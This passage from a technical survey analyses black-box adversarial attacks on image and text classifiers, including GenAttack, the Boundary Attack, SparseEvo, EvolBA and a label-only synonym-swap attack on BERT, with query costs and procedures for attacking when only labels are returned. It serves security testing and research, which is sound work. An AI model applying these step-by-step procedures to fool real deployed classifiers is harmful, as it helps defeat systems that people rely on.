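| After each correct bit | 340 |

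Three intermediate signals cut the search from over a million steps to under a thousand. A plateau is therefore a serious obstacle only when many things must go right by chance before the fitness changes. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) describes a test function with a milder plateau, which the same kind of algorithm crosses in time proportional to the plateau's length.

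### Rounded scores

Some models could return rounded scores. The score then changes in small jumps and stays flat between them. Two candidates tie only if their scores round to the same value, which requires the unrounded scores to differ by less than the rounding step.

The six candidates have target scores between 0.010 and 0.020. The table shows GenAttack's fitness at a temperature of 0.3, recalculated after rounding these scores, with 0.015 rounded up to 0.02.

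| Decimal places | Different fitness values | Candidate 5's chance of selection | Smallest target score that doesn't round to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |

With three decimal places, the search works as it did before. With two, candidates 3 and 5 tie, but both still rank above the other four. With one, all six tie, and the search has no basis for choosing among candidates until one reaches 0.05.

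A targeted attack is hardest at the start, because the target class's score is often tiny. The pig image's score for "wild boar" is 0.00032, which has to rise about sixteenfold before it no longer rounds to zero at two decimal places. The 997 classes outside the image's top three share less than a millionth of the probability, so a typical one has a score below a billionth. That score would have to rise by a factor of several hundred thousand before it no longer rounded to zero even at three decimal places.

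An untargeted attack needs a smaller change to the input than a targeted one before its fitness changes. Its fitness depends on the correct class's score, and when scores are rounded to two decimal places, that score stays at 1.00 only until it drops below 0.995.

Rounding also briefly makes crossover useless in GenAttack's released code. While the target's score rounds to zero, every candidate has a fitness of about −69. The first candidate with a returned score of 0.01 jumps to −4.6, and the softmax then selects it as practically every parent. Crossover therefore has nothing to mix in the next generation, although mutation soon makes the children differ again.

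The nearest measured case involves rounding the picture instead of the scores. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a classifier that reduces colour depth as a defence, so two candidates that rounded to the same picture would have had the same fitness. On CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded on 93% of pictures, but it needed more than three times as many queries as without the defence. This suggests that ties between some candidates slow the search without stopping it, though coarser scores could behave differently.

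### When random changes are enough

A search without feedback can still succeed if images that fool the classifier are common. This happens most often in untargeted attacks on fragile models, where any wrong label counts as success. In tests by Suya and colleagues, for example, Square Attack sometimes succeeded on its first query. Hiding the scores wouldn't have prevented those successes, because the attack hadn't yet used any.

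Random word changes can also flip a text classifier's label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that starts by replacing words with randomly chosen synonyms until the label changes or 30% of the words have been replaced. This step needs only labels. The genetic algorithm that follows also works without scores, because its fitness is the similarity between the altered text and the original.

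A large perturbation limit also helps, since stronger noise destroys more of what the classifier relies on. It helps targeted attacks less, because badly damaging an image doesn't necessarily make it look like the chosen class to the classifier.

Some pictures also start beside the decision boundary. If the model gives "hog" 0.51 and "wild boar" 0.49, a small random change may be enough to switch the label. *BlackboxBench* visualises the boundaries around individual pictures and finds that pictures that are hard to attack lie far from them. A label-only run of GenAttack would therefore succeed mostly on the easiest pictures, and a test set with many of them could make the search seem to still work. An attacker can also get such a start by beginning with a misclassified picture, but that changes the search's objective.

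### Arguments and a missing experiment

Maheshwary and colleagues say that the strategy of the 2018 genetic text attack "will fail" when the model doesn't provide probabilities. They infer this from how the algorithm works rather than from a measurement. Zhao and colleagues make a broader claim, that existing combinatorial optimisation methods become almost ineffective or inapplicable when the loss has only two values. They don't test it on a genetic algorithm either, and their own attack smooths the loss before optimising it.

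The argument is strong for targeted attacks because the tie follows from the fitness formula, whatever the classifier. It doesn't give a success rate, which depends on how often random noise works. There seems to be no published run of GenAttack with its scores replaced by ones and zeros, although this would take only a small change to the code.

A good test would use the same pictures, targets, limit and query cap for three attacks: GenAttack with scores, GenAttack with labels, and independent random noise. If the argument is right, GenAttack with labels should do no better than random noise, and perhaps slightly worse because its candidates are closely related. The test should report targeted and untargeted attacks separately, since lucky untargeted successes could hide the difference.

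The random-noise run also gives an estimate of the share of successful patterns. If three million independent queries produce no success, the share is below about one in a million with 95% confidence. Running that many queries is expensive on a paid service but feasible for someone who owns the model.

### Recognising the failure in a log

A failed attack on a robust model and a failed attack without scores can both end at the query cap with no adversarial example. The difference shows in the fitness of the whole population. In an ordinary stall, the elite stops improving but the other candidates still have different fitness values. Without scores, all the values are identical. A tester can check for the following signs:

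- The model's raw output contains only ones and zeros, or a class name that the attack code converts into ones and zeros.
- The best fitness is the same in every generation. It is −69.08 in GenAttack's released code and −1 in MindArmour's version. An implementation without a small added constant shows minus infinity or "not a number".
- Every candidate has the same chance of selection, which is 0.167 with a population of six.
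- The elite never changes, or it changes at random without any change in fitness.
- The mutation rate drops at perfectly regular intervals, every 100 generations in the paper's version and every 300 in the released code, until it reaches its minimum.
- Most successes come in the first generation, and the overall success rate is no higher than that of random noise with the same limit and number of queries.

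Rounded scores can produce several of these signs for part of a run, so the tester should also look for long stretches of identical fitness followed by sudden jumps. If the owner can restore the full scores, rerunning the attack on a few of the failed pictures with the same settings will show whether the missing scores caused the failure.

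## Estimating the missing score from repeated label queries

A model that returns only the label "hog" for a picture may return "wild boar" for some slightly noisier versions of it. An attacker can query many noisy copies of a candidate and use the share that get the wanted label as the candidate's fitness. This share is a *proxy score*, an estimate of the model's confidence in that label.

Suppose the model labels 12 of 50 copies of one candidate "wild boar", and 20 of 50 copies of another. Their proxy scores are 0.24 and 0.40, so the second ranks higher even though the model labels both candidates themselves "hog". The genetic algorithm can then choose its elite and parents as before.

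Against a randomised defence, GenAttack averages over 32 queries, a technique that *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) calls resampling. But most classifiers always return the same label for the same picture, so repeating a query gives no new information, and the attacker has to vary the picture by adding noise.

### The formulas

Ilyas and colleagues designed their proxy score for services that return a ranked list of k labels without scores, where k may be 1. They first turn the target's place in the list into a number:

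R(x) = k − rank(y_adv | x).

The formula works if the top label has rank 0 and a label missing from the list has rank k. The paper defines the top label's rank as 1, which doesn't work when k = 1. With a list of five labels, a target in first place gives R = 5, one in third place gives 3, and a missing one gives 0. With a single label, R is 1 if the model returns the target and 0 otherwise.

The proxy score is the average of R over random noise δ, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount between −μ and μ:

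S(x) = E_δ [R(x + δ)].

The attacker can't calculate this average exactly, but can estimate it from n noisy copies:

Ŝ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ R(x + δᵢ).

Ilyas and colleagues use 50 copies and set μ to 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 8-bit scale. Noise this small suits a model that accepts exact pixel values. If a candidate is already an 8-bit image and the service rounds its input to 8 bits, the rounding removes the noise and all 50 queries are identical.

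### Starting from a picture of the target class

Ilyas and colleagues start from a photograph of an airliner and turn it into the pig while keeping the label "airliner". If the attack started from the pig, every noisy copy would probably be labeled "hog" and the proxy score for "airliner" would be zero. The researchers first developed this procedure for services that return scores for only the top few classes, where the target is usually missing at first.

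It works as follows:

1. Take a photograph of the target class and clip it so that no pixel value differs from the original picture's by more than 0.5. Where the airliner has 0.9 and the pig has 0.2, the value becomes 0.7.
2. Estimate which direction raises the target's score, using natural evolution strategies, and move the picture that way.
3. Lower the limit by 0.001 and clip again. If the target drops out of the returned list, try a shorter move. If that fails too, go back to the larger limit and halve the reduction.
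4. Stop when the limit has reached 0.05 and the target is the top label.

The second step of the printed algorithm subtracts the estimated gradient of the target's score, which would lower the score. An implementation has to add the gradient instead.

Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on Google's image service, which returned scores for at most ten labels. For a photograph of skiers, those labels didn't include "dog". Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture that looked like the skiing photograph, with no pixel value differing from it by more than 0.1, and the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. They give no success rate or query count for this service.

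When the model returns only labels, the procedure is the same except that the proxy score Ŝ replaces the target's score. Each gradient estimate compares 50 altered pictures, and each picture needs 50 noisy copies, so one estimate takes 2,500 queries. At the start, the proxy score is as uninformative as it would be at the pig, because every noisy copy of the airliner is labelled "airliner". As the limit shrinks, the picture moves towards the decision boundary, where the proxy score begins to vary.

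### What each missing score costs

Ilyas and colleagues tested all three kinds of access on Inception-v3, with random target classes and a final limit of 0.05. The table's last column is the median divided by the number of queries needed for one gradient estimate, not counting the few that check the label.

| What the model returns | Pictures | Success rate | Median queries | Gradient estimates |
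|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | about 230 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | about 990 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | about 1,080 |

When the classifier returns only the top score, the attack takes about four times as many steps as when it returns every score. Much of this increase comes from having to move gradually from one photograph to the other, since lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.05 by 0.001 at a time takes at least 450 reductions. Removing the last score hardly changes the number of steps, but each step then needs 50 times as many queries. The noisy copies therefore account for almost all of the rise from 49,624 queries to 2.7 million.

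The success rates of 93.6% and 90% are too close to tell apart, because a rate of 90% measured on 100 pictures has a standard error of three percentage points. But at the 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand queries, the median attack costs about $17 when the classifier returns all scores and $4,050 when it returns only labels.

Suya and colleagues adapted techniques from full-score attacks to the setting where the attacker sees only the top few scores. Their attack beat earlier ones in that setting but still did worse than attacks that use only the label. A few scores should help an attacker, who can always ignore them and run a label-only attack, so the shortfall reflects how little work has gone into this setting.

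### One genetic algorithm with and without scores

The attack by Ilyas and colleagues has no crossover and no lasting population. The closest published test of a genetic algorithm seems to be by Chen and colleagues, who ran POBA-GA on VGG19 with and without scores. Without scores, they query 100 noisy copies of each candidate and calculate the share of copies assigned to each class. These shares replace the scores in POBA-GA's fitness function, which subtracts the correct class's score from the highest score among the wrong classes.

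The untargeted attack succeeded on 98% of pictures when the classifier returned scores and on 73% when it returned only labels. The average number of queries to the first success rose from 536 to 6,276.

Chen and colleagues write that the number of queries rises "about 100 times", mainly because each candidate needs 100 queries, but their own figures show a rise of only 12 times. Those figures are also hard to reconcile with the method. At 100 queries per candidate, 6,276 queries cover about 63 candidates, little more than one generation of 50. With scores, the search needed 536 candidates, or nearly 11 generations, and it is unlikely to need fewer when it has worse information.

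A dropped digit would explain this best. If the true figure were about 62,760, the factor would be 117 and the search would have tested about 628 candidates, slightly more than it tested with scores.

The figure could also be right if it covers only successful attacks and most of those succeeded in the first generation or two. The 73% would then be easy pictures, which the classifier nearly mislabels with the starting noise alone, and the proxy score would have contributed little.

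If, as a third possibility, 6,276 counts candidates, the total would be 627,600 queries and the factor about 1,170, which doesn't match the text either. The paper doesn't give enough detail to decide between these readings. A tester planning a similar run should allow 100 queries per candidate, or at least 53,600 queries for an average success, instead of relying on the factor of 12.

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in the success rate to the difference between the estimated and the real confidence, and suggest more copies or more generations. More copies would reduce the random error, but the estimate probably also has a bias that they would not remove. The noise in the copies has a variance of 30, while the starting perturbations have variances of 5 to 25 and affect only 5,000 to 15,000 points. The copies therefore contain more noise than the attack itself put into the picture, and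 their labels depend on the model's robustness to noise as well as its confidence in the candidate.

The comparison also has no control for attacks that succeed through random noise alone. Running the attack with plain labels and no noisy copies, under the same query limit, would show how much of the loss the proxy score recovers.

### How many copies are enough

A share estimated from n copies has a standard error of

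√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true share. For p = 0.5 and 100 copies this is 0.05, so an estimate of 0.45 or 0.55 would be unremarkable.

Comparing two candidates is even harder because both estimates are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07. If the true shares are 0.50 and 0.51, the search will rank them correctly about 56% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

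The table gives this chance for several gaps, with true shares near 0.5 and ties split evenly. The last column shows how many copies of each candidate are needed to rank the candidates correctly 95% of the time.

| Gap between true shares | Chance of correct ranking with 100 copies | Copies needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 92% | 135 |
| 0.05 | 76% | 540 |
| 0.02 | 61% | 3,400 |
| 0.01 | 56% | 13,500 |

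Halving the gap quadruples the number of copies needed. With 2,500 copies, each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, and the attack would still rank two candidates one percentage point apart in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. With 13,500 copies and GenAttack's population of six, a single generation would take 81,000 queries, more than seven times what the attack needs for an ImageNet picture when it has scores.

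Sampling error can also look like progress. If six candidates all have a true share of 0.5, the highest of their six estimates will average about 0.56. The candidate with that estimate would become the elite, and the next generation would inherit from it even though it is no better than the others. GenAttack's selection rule makes this worse, because at a temperature of 0.3, a candidate with an estimate of 0.55 is twice as likely to become a parent as one with an estimate of 0.50. Querying fresh copies of the elite before accepting an improvement removes most of these false gains.

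Using the same noise patterns for every candidate takes far fewer queries than adding copies. Suppose the boundary is flat and one candidate is slightly closer to the target class than another. Any pattern that carries the farther candidate across also carries the nearer one across, so their labels differ only when a pattern carries the nearer one across alone. With true shares of 0.50 and 0.51, this happens for one pattern in a hundred. About 300 shared patterns then give a 95% chance of revealing the difference, compared with 13,500 separate ones. Real boundaries curve, so the reduction would be smaller in practice.

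There is also a theoretical reason not to simply raise the number of copies. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) studies an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one child on a noisy test problem. It proves that as the number of evaluations per candidate grows, the running time falls from exponential to polynomial and then becomes exponential again. It also constructs problems where no fixed number of evaluations works but using a population does, and one where only a number that adapts during the search works. These problems are artificial and have their own kinds of noise, so the results don't show how many copies an attack on a classifier should use. They do support testing several numbers of copies, or using more copies only when candidates' estimated scores are close.

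### Where every copy gets the same label

All these calculations assume that some copies get the wanted label and others don't. Far from the decision boundary, that assumption fails.

Noise of up to 0.001 per pixel value moves an Inception-v3 input image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.3, but nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. The movement perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of only about 0.0006 across noisy copies. The table uses this standard deviation as its unit and treats the boundary as flat.

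| Distance to the boundary | Share of copies with the wanted label | Chance that at least one of 100 copies gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 1 unit | 16% | nearly 100% |
| 2 units | 2.3% | 90% |
| 3 units | 0.13% | 13% |
| 4 units | 0.003% | 0.3% |

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, give a general bound for noise of a fixed Euclidean length. At a distance of c units, the share of copies that land on the other side is at most

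(2/c) exp(−c²/2).

At ten units this is about 4 × 10⁻²³. The paper also reports that a white-box targeted attack on ImageNet pictures needs a Euclidean change of about 0.96, which is more than 1,600 units, so an original picture is far outside the region where this proxy score works.

If no copy of any candidate gets the wanted label, every proxy score is zero and the search is on a plateau again. With 100 copies per candidate, the attack also makes 100 times as many queries for each one. If a single copy then gets the wanted label by chance, it has too much influence on the search, as the first non-zero score does when a model rounds its scores.

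Stronger noise lets the proxy score respond farther from the boundary, but it also makes differences between candidates harder to detect. With noise ten times as strong, the score responds at ten times the distance. A given move towards the boundary then changes the score by only a tenth as much, so detecting it takes about 100 times as many noisy copies.

With GenAttack's basic settings for large pictures, one mutation typically moves a child about 0.0003 towards or away from the boundary. Under the weak noise of Ilyas and colleagues, a parent with a share of 0.50 would have children at about 0.30 or 0.70, and 100 copies are easily enough to tell these apart. Under POBA-GA's noise, assuming its variance refers to the 0–255 pixel scale, the same mutation changes the share by about half a percentage point, so ranking parent and child correctly 95% of the time would take about 42,000 separate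 copies of each.

When a genetic algorithm starts at the original picture, noise strong enough to reach the boundary is therefore too strong to show small improvements. In a targeted attack on a large picture, weaker noise helps only if the search already has a candidate next to the boundary of the target class.

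## Starting from a misclassified input and shrinking the change

An attacker who wants a photograph of a pig labelled "airliner" can start with a photograph of an airliner and gradually make it look like the pig, keeping only the versions that the model still labels "airliner". A search that ranks candidates by how close they are to the pig can work without the model's scores. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues also starts from a photograph of an airliner, but it uses 2,500 queries each time it estimates which way to change the image.

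### Closeness as the fitness

Write x for the original picture, x′ for a candidate and t for the target class. The search tries to

minimise d(x′, x), provided that the model labels x′ as t,

where d is a distance, such as the Euclidean one. In an untargeted attack, any label except the correct one will do. A genetic algorithm can use the fitness

−d(x′, x) if the label meets the condition, and −∞ if it doesn't.

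Suppose the model labels five of six candidates "airliner", at distances of 60.2, 59.9, 59.6, 59.1 and 58.7 from the pig. The one at 58.7 becomes the elite. The sixth is closer, at 57.9, but the model labels it "hog", so the search discards it. Without the "airliner" requirement, the search would return to the pig, which has a distance of zero.

The attacker has both pictures and can calculate the distance between them exactly, without a query. Only checking the label requires a query, so each candidate needs one query instead of the 50 or 100 that a proxy score needs. The attacker can also calculate the distance first and skip the query for a child that is farther away than the candidate it would replace. Selection, crossover and mutation work as they did with confidence scores.

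### The Boundary Attack

This reversal comes from the Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It works as follows:

1. For a targeted attack, start from any picture that the model assigns to the target class. For an untargeted attack, draw random pixel values until the model returns a wrong label.
2. Take a random step sideways, to a point at the same distance from the original, and check the label.
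3. If the label still meets the condition, take a small step towards the original and check again.
4. Keep the new picture if it passes. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.

The attack adjusts the length of both steps. When the decision boundary is flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of those steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attack shortens them. This also keeps each returned label informative.

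In evolutionary terms, the Boundary Attack has one parent and one child, with no crossover. It doesn't need a population, and it needs only labels because it minimises the distance to the original input, which it can calculate without the classifier's scores.

In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues turned a photograph of a Dalmatian into one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only a cat, but the model still classified it as a Dalmatian. Untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, continued until the change stopped shrinking, took an average of 1.2 million queries per picture over 20 pictures.

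The final changes were about as small as those of white-box attacks. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the published medians for ResNet-50 correspond to a Euclidean distance of about 0.12 for the Boundary Attack and 0.18 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. In targeted attacks on VGG-19, the Boundary Attack needed somewhat larger changes, about 1.22 compared with 0.93 for Carlini–Wagner.

The Boundary Attack also succeeded against defensive distillation, a training method that pushes the model's scores so close to 0 and 1 that gradients vanish. Such scores could also leave many candidates in a score-based genetic algorithm tied. The Boundary Attack uses only the label, which doesn't depend on how extreme the scores are. On MNIST, it found changes of nearly the same size with and without the defence. On CIFAR-10, the median distance rose by about half with the defence.

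Alzantot and colleagues write that a method with partial access to the model's output takes about 72 times as many queries as GenAttack on an ImageNet model. Their reference list shows that they mean the Boundary Attack. They don't explain the figure, but if it comes from the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries, GenAttack's average would be about 16,700, which is plausible given its median of 11,081.

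The factor of 72 is a poor measure of how many more queries an attack needs without scores. The 1.2 million queries are for untargeted attacks that ran until the change stopped shrinking, while GenAttack's attacks are targeted and stop once they succeed within a limit of 0.05 per pixel value. Untargeted attacks are easier, but running until the change stops shrinking takes many more queries, so the factor could be too high or too low.

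### Evolving a text back towards its original wording

Maheshwary and colleagues' label-only text attack applies the same idea with a full genetic algorithm. Its fitness function measures how close each candidate is in meaning to the original text, using a separate language model that the attacker runs.

Once random synonyms have changed the label, the attack undoes as many swaps as it can. It first restores each original word on its own and checks whether the label stays wrong. It then permanently undoes the swaps that passed this test, one at a time, starting with the one whose removal leaves the text most similar to the original. It stops when undoing the next swap would bring back the correct label.

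The genetic algorithm then works on the swaps that remain. Mutation picks one of them and tries the original word again. If that restores the correct label, mutation tries up to 50 synonyms and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong. Crossover takes each word at random from either parent, and the algorithm discards children that the model classifies correctly. The text most similar to the original so far passes unchanged into the next generation.

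In one published example, the attack changed only one word, turning "Highly watchable stuff" into "Exceedingly watchable stuff", and the label went from positive to negative.

The table shows the average share of words changed in attacks on the language model BERT. IMDB consists of film reviews, Yelp of business reviews, and SNLI of sentence pairs like those in the 2018 attack.

| Steps used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
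|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms only | 20.1% | 24.3% | 34.6% |
| Random synonyms, then undoing swaps | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Random synonyms, then evolution | 4.2% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 3.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

Undoing swaps shrinks the change considerably with few queries. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so the attack swaps at most about 64 of them, and the random swaps and the undoing together take no more than about 190 queries. Evolution then cuts the share of changed words from 6.0% to 3.1%, but it needs many more queries.

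The success rates are higher than those of the 2018 genetic attack, which uses scores:

| Data and target model | Label-only attack | Words changed | 2018 attack with scores | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, WordLSTM | 99.8% | 2.9% | 97.0% | 14.7% |
| SNLI, InferSent | 96.6% | 17.7% | 70.0% | 23.0% |

The comparison shows that a genetic algorithm can succeed on nearly every text without scores, but not that labels are more useful than scores. The newer attack chooses from up to 50 synonyms per word, while the 2018 attack tries only four. The rates for the 2018 attack also match those in its own paper, so Maheshwary and colleagues probably quoted them instead of rerunning the attack, and the target models may differ.

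The random synonym swaps change the label, and every later step, including evolution, makes the change to the text smaller. On SNLI, this shrinking also affects the success rate, because Maheshwary and colleagues discard results with more than 25% of the words changed, and random swaps alone exceed that on average.

The paper gives no query counts, but its settings give an upper bound. With a population of 30, each generation carries over the best text and creates 29 children. Every child takes one query after crossover, one to try the original word and up to 50 to try synonyms, so a generation takes at most

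29 × (1 + 1 + 50) = 1,508 queries,

and 100 generations take at most 150,800.

The actual number of queries should be much lower, because the attack mutates each position at most 25 times. If that cap covers the whole run, an IMDB review with 13 swaps left would need at most 25 × 13 × 51 queries for mutation and 2,900 for crossover, or about 19,500 in total. The 2018 attack uses about 6,200 queries in a run that fails.

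For a short SNLI sentence with two swaps left, the same calculation gives 5,450 queries, but there are only 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible texts. Trying them all would take fewer queries and guarantee finding the best one, so the genetic search is only worth using on longer texts.

Parent selection also contributes little. The algorithm applies a softmax without a temperature to the similarities, so a text with a similarity of 0.89 is only about 9% more likely to become a parent than one with 0.80. Most of the progress must come from keeping the best text and choosing the best synonym in each mutation.

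### Evolving a mask of changed pixels

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduces SparseEvo, an attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible. Each candidate is a mask with one bit per pixel. A 1 gives the pixel its colour from the starting picture (the airliner, in our example), and a 0 keeps its colour from the original picture (the pig).

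Each round has four steps:

1. Combine the best mask with two others picked at random.
2. Choose a fixed fraction of the child's 1s at random and switch them to 0, which restores those pixels.
3. Build the picture and query the model.
4. Replace the worst mask in the population if the child is fitter.

A round takes one query, however large the population is. The mask also means the search doesn't have to choose colours, as One Pixel Attack does for every pixel it changes. But SparseEvo can't find an adversarial example that needs a colour the starting picture doesn't have at that pixel.

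In one targeted example, Vo and colleagues got a picture of a traffic light classified as a street sign by changing 78 of its 50,176 pixels, using at most 10,000 queries. They report that SparseEvo needs far fewer queries than Pointwise, an earlier label-only attack that restores pixels greedily.

Later results are less flattering. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, compare SparseEvo with an attack that uses reinforcement learning to decide how many changed values to restore at once and in what order. These are the targeted success rates:

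| Target | Share of the input that may change | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25% | 61% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.5% | 29.0% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.5% | 15.5% | 73.0% |

Pointwise failed on every CIFAR-10 picture. Part of RLGPA's lead may come from Zhou and colleagues' choice to count changed colour values rather than changed pixels, since RLGPA can restore one colour value of a pixel while leaving the other two altered. A limit of 0.5% allows about 750 changed values in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. RLGPA could spread these over 750 pixels, but SparseEvo changes whole pixels, so it could alter only about 250. Even so, these results suggest that a failed SparseEvo run is weak evidence that no sparse adversarial example exists.

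A mask also can't keep the changed pixels together, which is necessary for a sticker-like patch. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) uses a different encoding for this reason. Its attack, DevoPatch, uses differential evolution on whole numbers to search for the patch's location and shape, again from labels alone.

### Learning which steps keep the label

The Boundary Attack draws its sideways steps at random, without learning from earlier ones. Evolutionary Attack draws its noise from a modified CMA-ES, which adapts to the results of earlier steps. Dong and co-workers published it in 2019 as *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. *BlackboxBench* attributes the attack's efficiency to this adaptation, because the learned distribution captures the local geometry of the search directions. For example, if changes around the eyes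 rarely alter the classifier's answer, later steps can change that area more.

The method suits a face-recognition system that returns only "match" or "no match", since the search needs only that answer. It is less suitable for changing only a few pixels, because CMA-ES varies continuous numbers and normally changes all of them at once. Vo and colleagues say that reducing the changes from such an attack to a few pixels afterwards isn't effective.

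*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) is a more recent attack with a similar approach. It runs the diagonal version of CMA-ES on all 150,528 colour values of a picture, without a coarser grid. It minimises a fitness function equal to the Euclidean distance from the original, plus a penalty of 1,000 if the model still gives the correct label.

The attack starts from random noise that the model misclassifies and uses binary search along the line to the original to find the boundary. Each generation then works as follows:

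1. Draw 117 noisy candidates around the current picture and query each one.
2. Calculate a direction from all 117. Misclassified candidates pull the picture towards themselves, with more weight for those closer to the original. Correctly classified ones push it away.
3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the model returns a wrong label.
4. Use another binary search to move back towards the original. If the result is farther away than before, try a shorter step, up to three times.

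Step 2 uses the label both to accept or reject candidates and to estimate which direction is better. If the model classifies a candidate correctly, the candidate has moved the wrong way, so the opposite direction is probably better. In the Boundary Attack, a rejected step gives almost no information except that the steps may be too long.

A generation takes at least 144 queries: 117 for the candidates, one for the step and 26 for the binary search. The cap of 30,000 queries therefore allows about 208 generations.

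Tajima and Ono ran untargeted attacks on 50 images. The table gives the average Euclidean distance from the original image. HopSkipJumpAttack is a non-evolutionary, label-only attack that estimates the direction of the decision boundary.

| Classifier | EvolBA, 2,000 queries | EvolBA, 10,000 | EvolBA, 30,000 | Boundary Attack, 30,000 | HopSkipJumpAttack, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 20.30 | 6.51 | 3.09 | 3.86 | 3.28 |
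| ResNet-50 | 23.88 | 6.78 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 3.07 |
| Inception-v3 | 21.54 | 3.70 | 1.85 | 2.05 | 31.48 |
| Vision transformer | 28.98 | 6.71 | 3.08 | 3.65 | 3.37 |

At 30,000 queries, EvolBA's changes are 10% to 20% smaller than the Boundary Attack's. They are slightly smaller than HopSkipJumpAttack's on two models and larger on ResNet-50. HopSkipJumpAttack's average change on Inception-v3 is about ten times as large as on the other models. A few runs that got stuck could have raised the average this much, and a median would show whether they did.

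The evidence for using 117 candidates is also weak. In a test on ten pictures, the average distance was 1.96 with 117 candidates, 2.17 with 156, and 2.02 with 195. These differences are small and irregular, so they may be due to chance.

### Finding the first misclassified input

An untargeted attack on images can usually start from random noise, but a better starting image saves queries early on. Tajima and Ono also tried starting from an image that kept the original's broad shapes but took its fine detail from a fractal, a mathematically generated pattern. After 2,000 queries on VGG19, the average distance was 15.67 with this start and 20.30 without it. By 10,000 queries, both versions had reached 6.51.

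In a targeted attack, the attacker needs to start from a real example that the model already assigns to the target class, because noise can't be relied on to produce that label. If the class is "airliner", any clear photograph of one should work. An example is harder to find if the class is one person's face or a rare defect in a factory part.

This is even harder with text. An attacker can blend an image of an airliner into one of a pig pixel by pixel, but can't expect the text to stay readable while turning a sports report into a financial one word by word. The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues avoids this problem because it is untargeted, so any wrong label will do. With two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, there is only one wrong label to find. A targeted attack on a classifier with ten topics would need random synonyms to happen to produce the chosen topic.

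The starting picture may also affect where the search ends. Tajima and Ono say that some starting pictures lead label-only attacks to poor local solutions. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one picture and found two different end points at similar distances, which is reassuring but only for that picture. A tester can take several photographs of the target class, use binary search to find the boundary between each one and the original, and continue from the boundary point closest to the original. Ten photographs with ten halvings each take about 100 queries. The choice matters even more for SparseEvo, because the starting picture also provides all the colours.

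### Why progress slows

On VGG19, EvolBA reduced the distance to the original image by 13.79 between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, but by only 0.90 between 20,000 and 30,000. At first, almost any move towards the original keeps the wrong label, but later the image is right next to the decision boundary and most such moves cross it. Brendel and colleagues also find that the boundary looks flatter as the attack gets closer to the original, so the steps towards it have to shrink. At the nearest point on a flat boundary, no step can reduce the distance and keep the wrong label.

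The same thing happens when the search restores pixels. Suppose 10,000 pixels have changed and 100 of them are essential for the wrong label. Restoring 50 at random misses all the essential ones about 60% of the time, so one query restores 30 pixels on average. Once only 200 changed pixels remain, 100 of them essential, restoring 50 at random almost always brings back the correct label. Restoring a single pixel keeps the wrong label half the time, so one query restores half a pixel on average.

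SparseEvo's mutation partly allows for this by restoring a fixed fraction of the changed pixels, so it restores fewer pixels as fewer remain changed. But the fraction doesn't shrink when a larger share of the remaining changed pixels becomes essential. Zhou and colleagues designed RLGPA to adjust the size and order of the groups based on the results of earlier attempts.

The best distance keeps falling, though slowly, whereas a score-based search that receives only labels stalls on a plateau. Long stretches without improvement are normal near the end of a run. If the distance never improves at all, the tester should suspect a fault in the starting image or in the check of its label.

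### Queries against the size of the change

GenAttack fixes the perturbation limit, and its search either reaches the target or doesn't. A search that starts from a misclassified picture has a wrong label from the first query. Its success rate is therefore 100% if the change can be any size, and otherwise depends on how small the change has to be and how many queries the attacker can make.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's average distance is 4.28 after 30,000 queries, and its median distance is about 0.12 after an average of 1.2 million queries. These figures come from different pictures and mix an average with a median, but they show how much the distance can depend on when the attack stops. An attacker who only needs a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier than one who wants the smallest possible change.

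EvolBA's result of 3.09 on VGG19 doesn't show how many of the 50 pictures meet GenAttack's limit of 0.05 per colour value, because EvolBA minimises the Euclidean distance, which allows a few values to change by much more than 0.05. If the change were spread evenly, it would be about 0.008 per value, well within the limit.

Using the largest pixel change as the fitness would make the results comparable, but it would guide evolution poorly. Many candidates would tie, because restoring a thousand pixels doesn't improve the fitness unless the pixel with the largest change is among them. It is easier to lower the limit on pixel changes gradually and clip the picture to it each time, as Ilyas and colleagues do.

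To compare a label-only search with GenAttack, a tester can run both on the same images with the same targets and count the queries the label-only search needs to bring the change within GenAttack's limit. Runs that hit the query cap first count as failures, even though they end with a misclassified image.

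## Judging whether hiding scores protects a classifier

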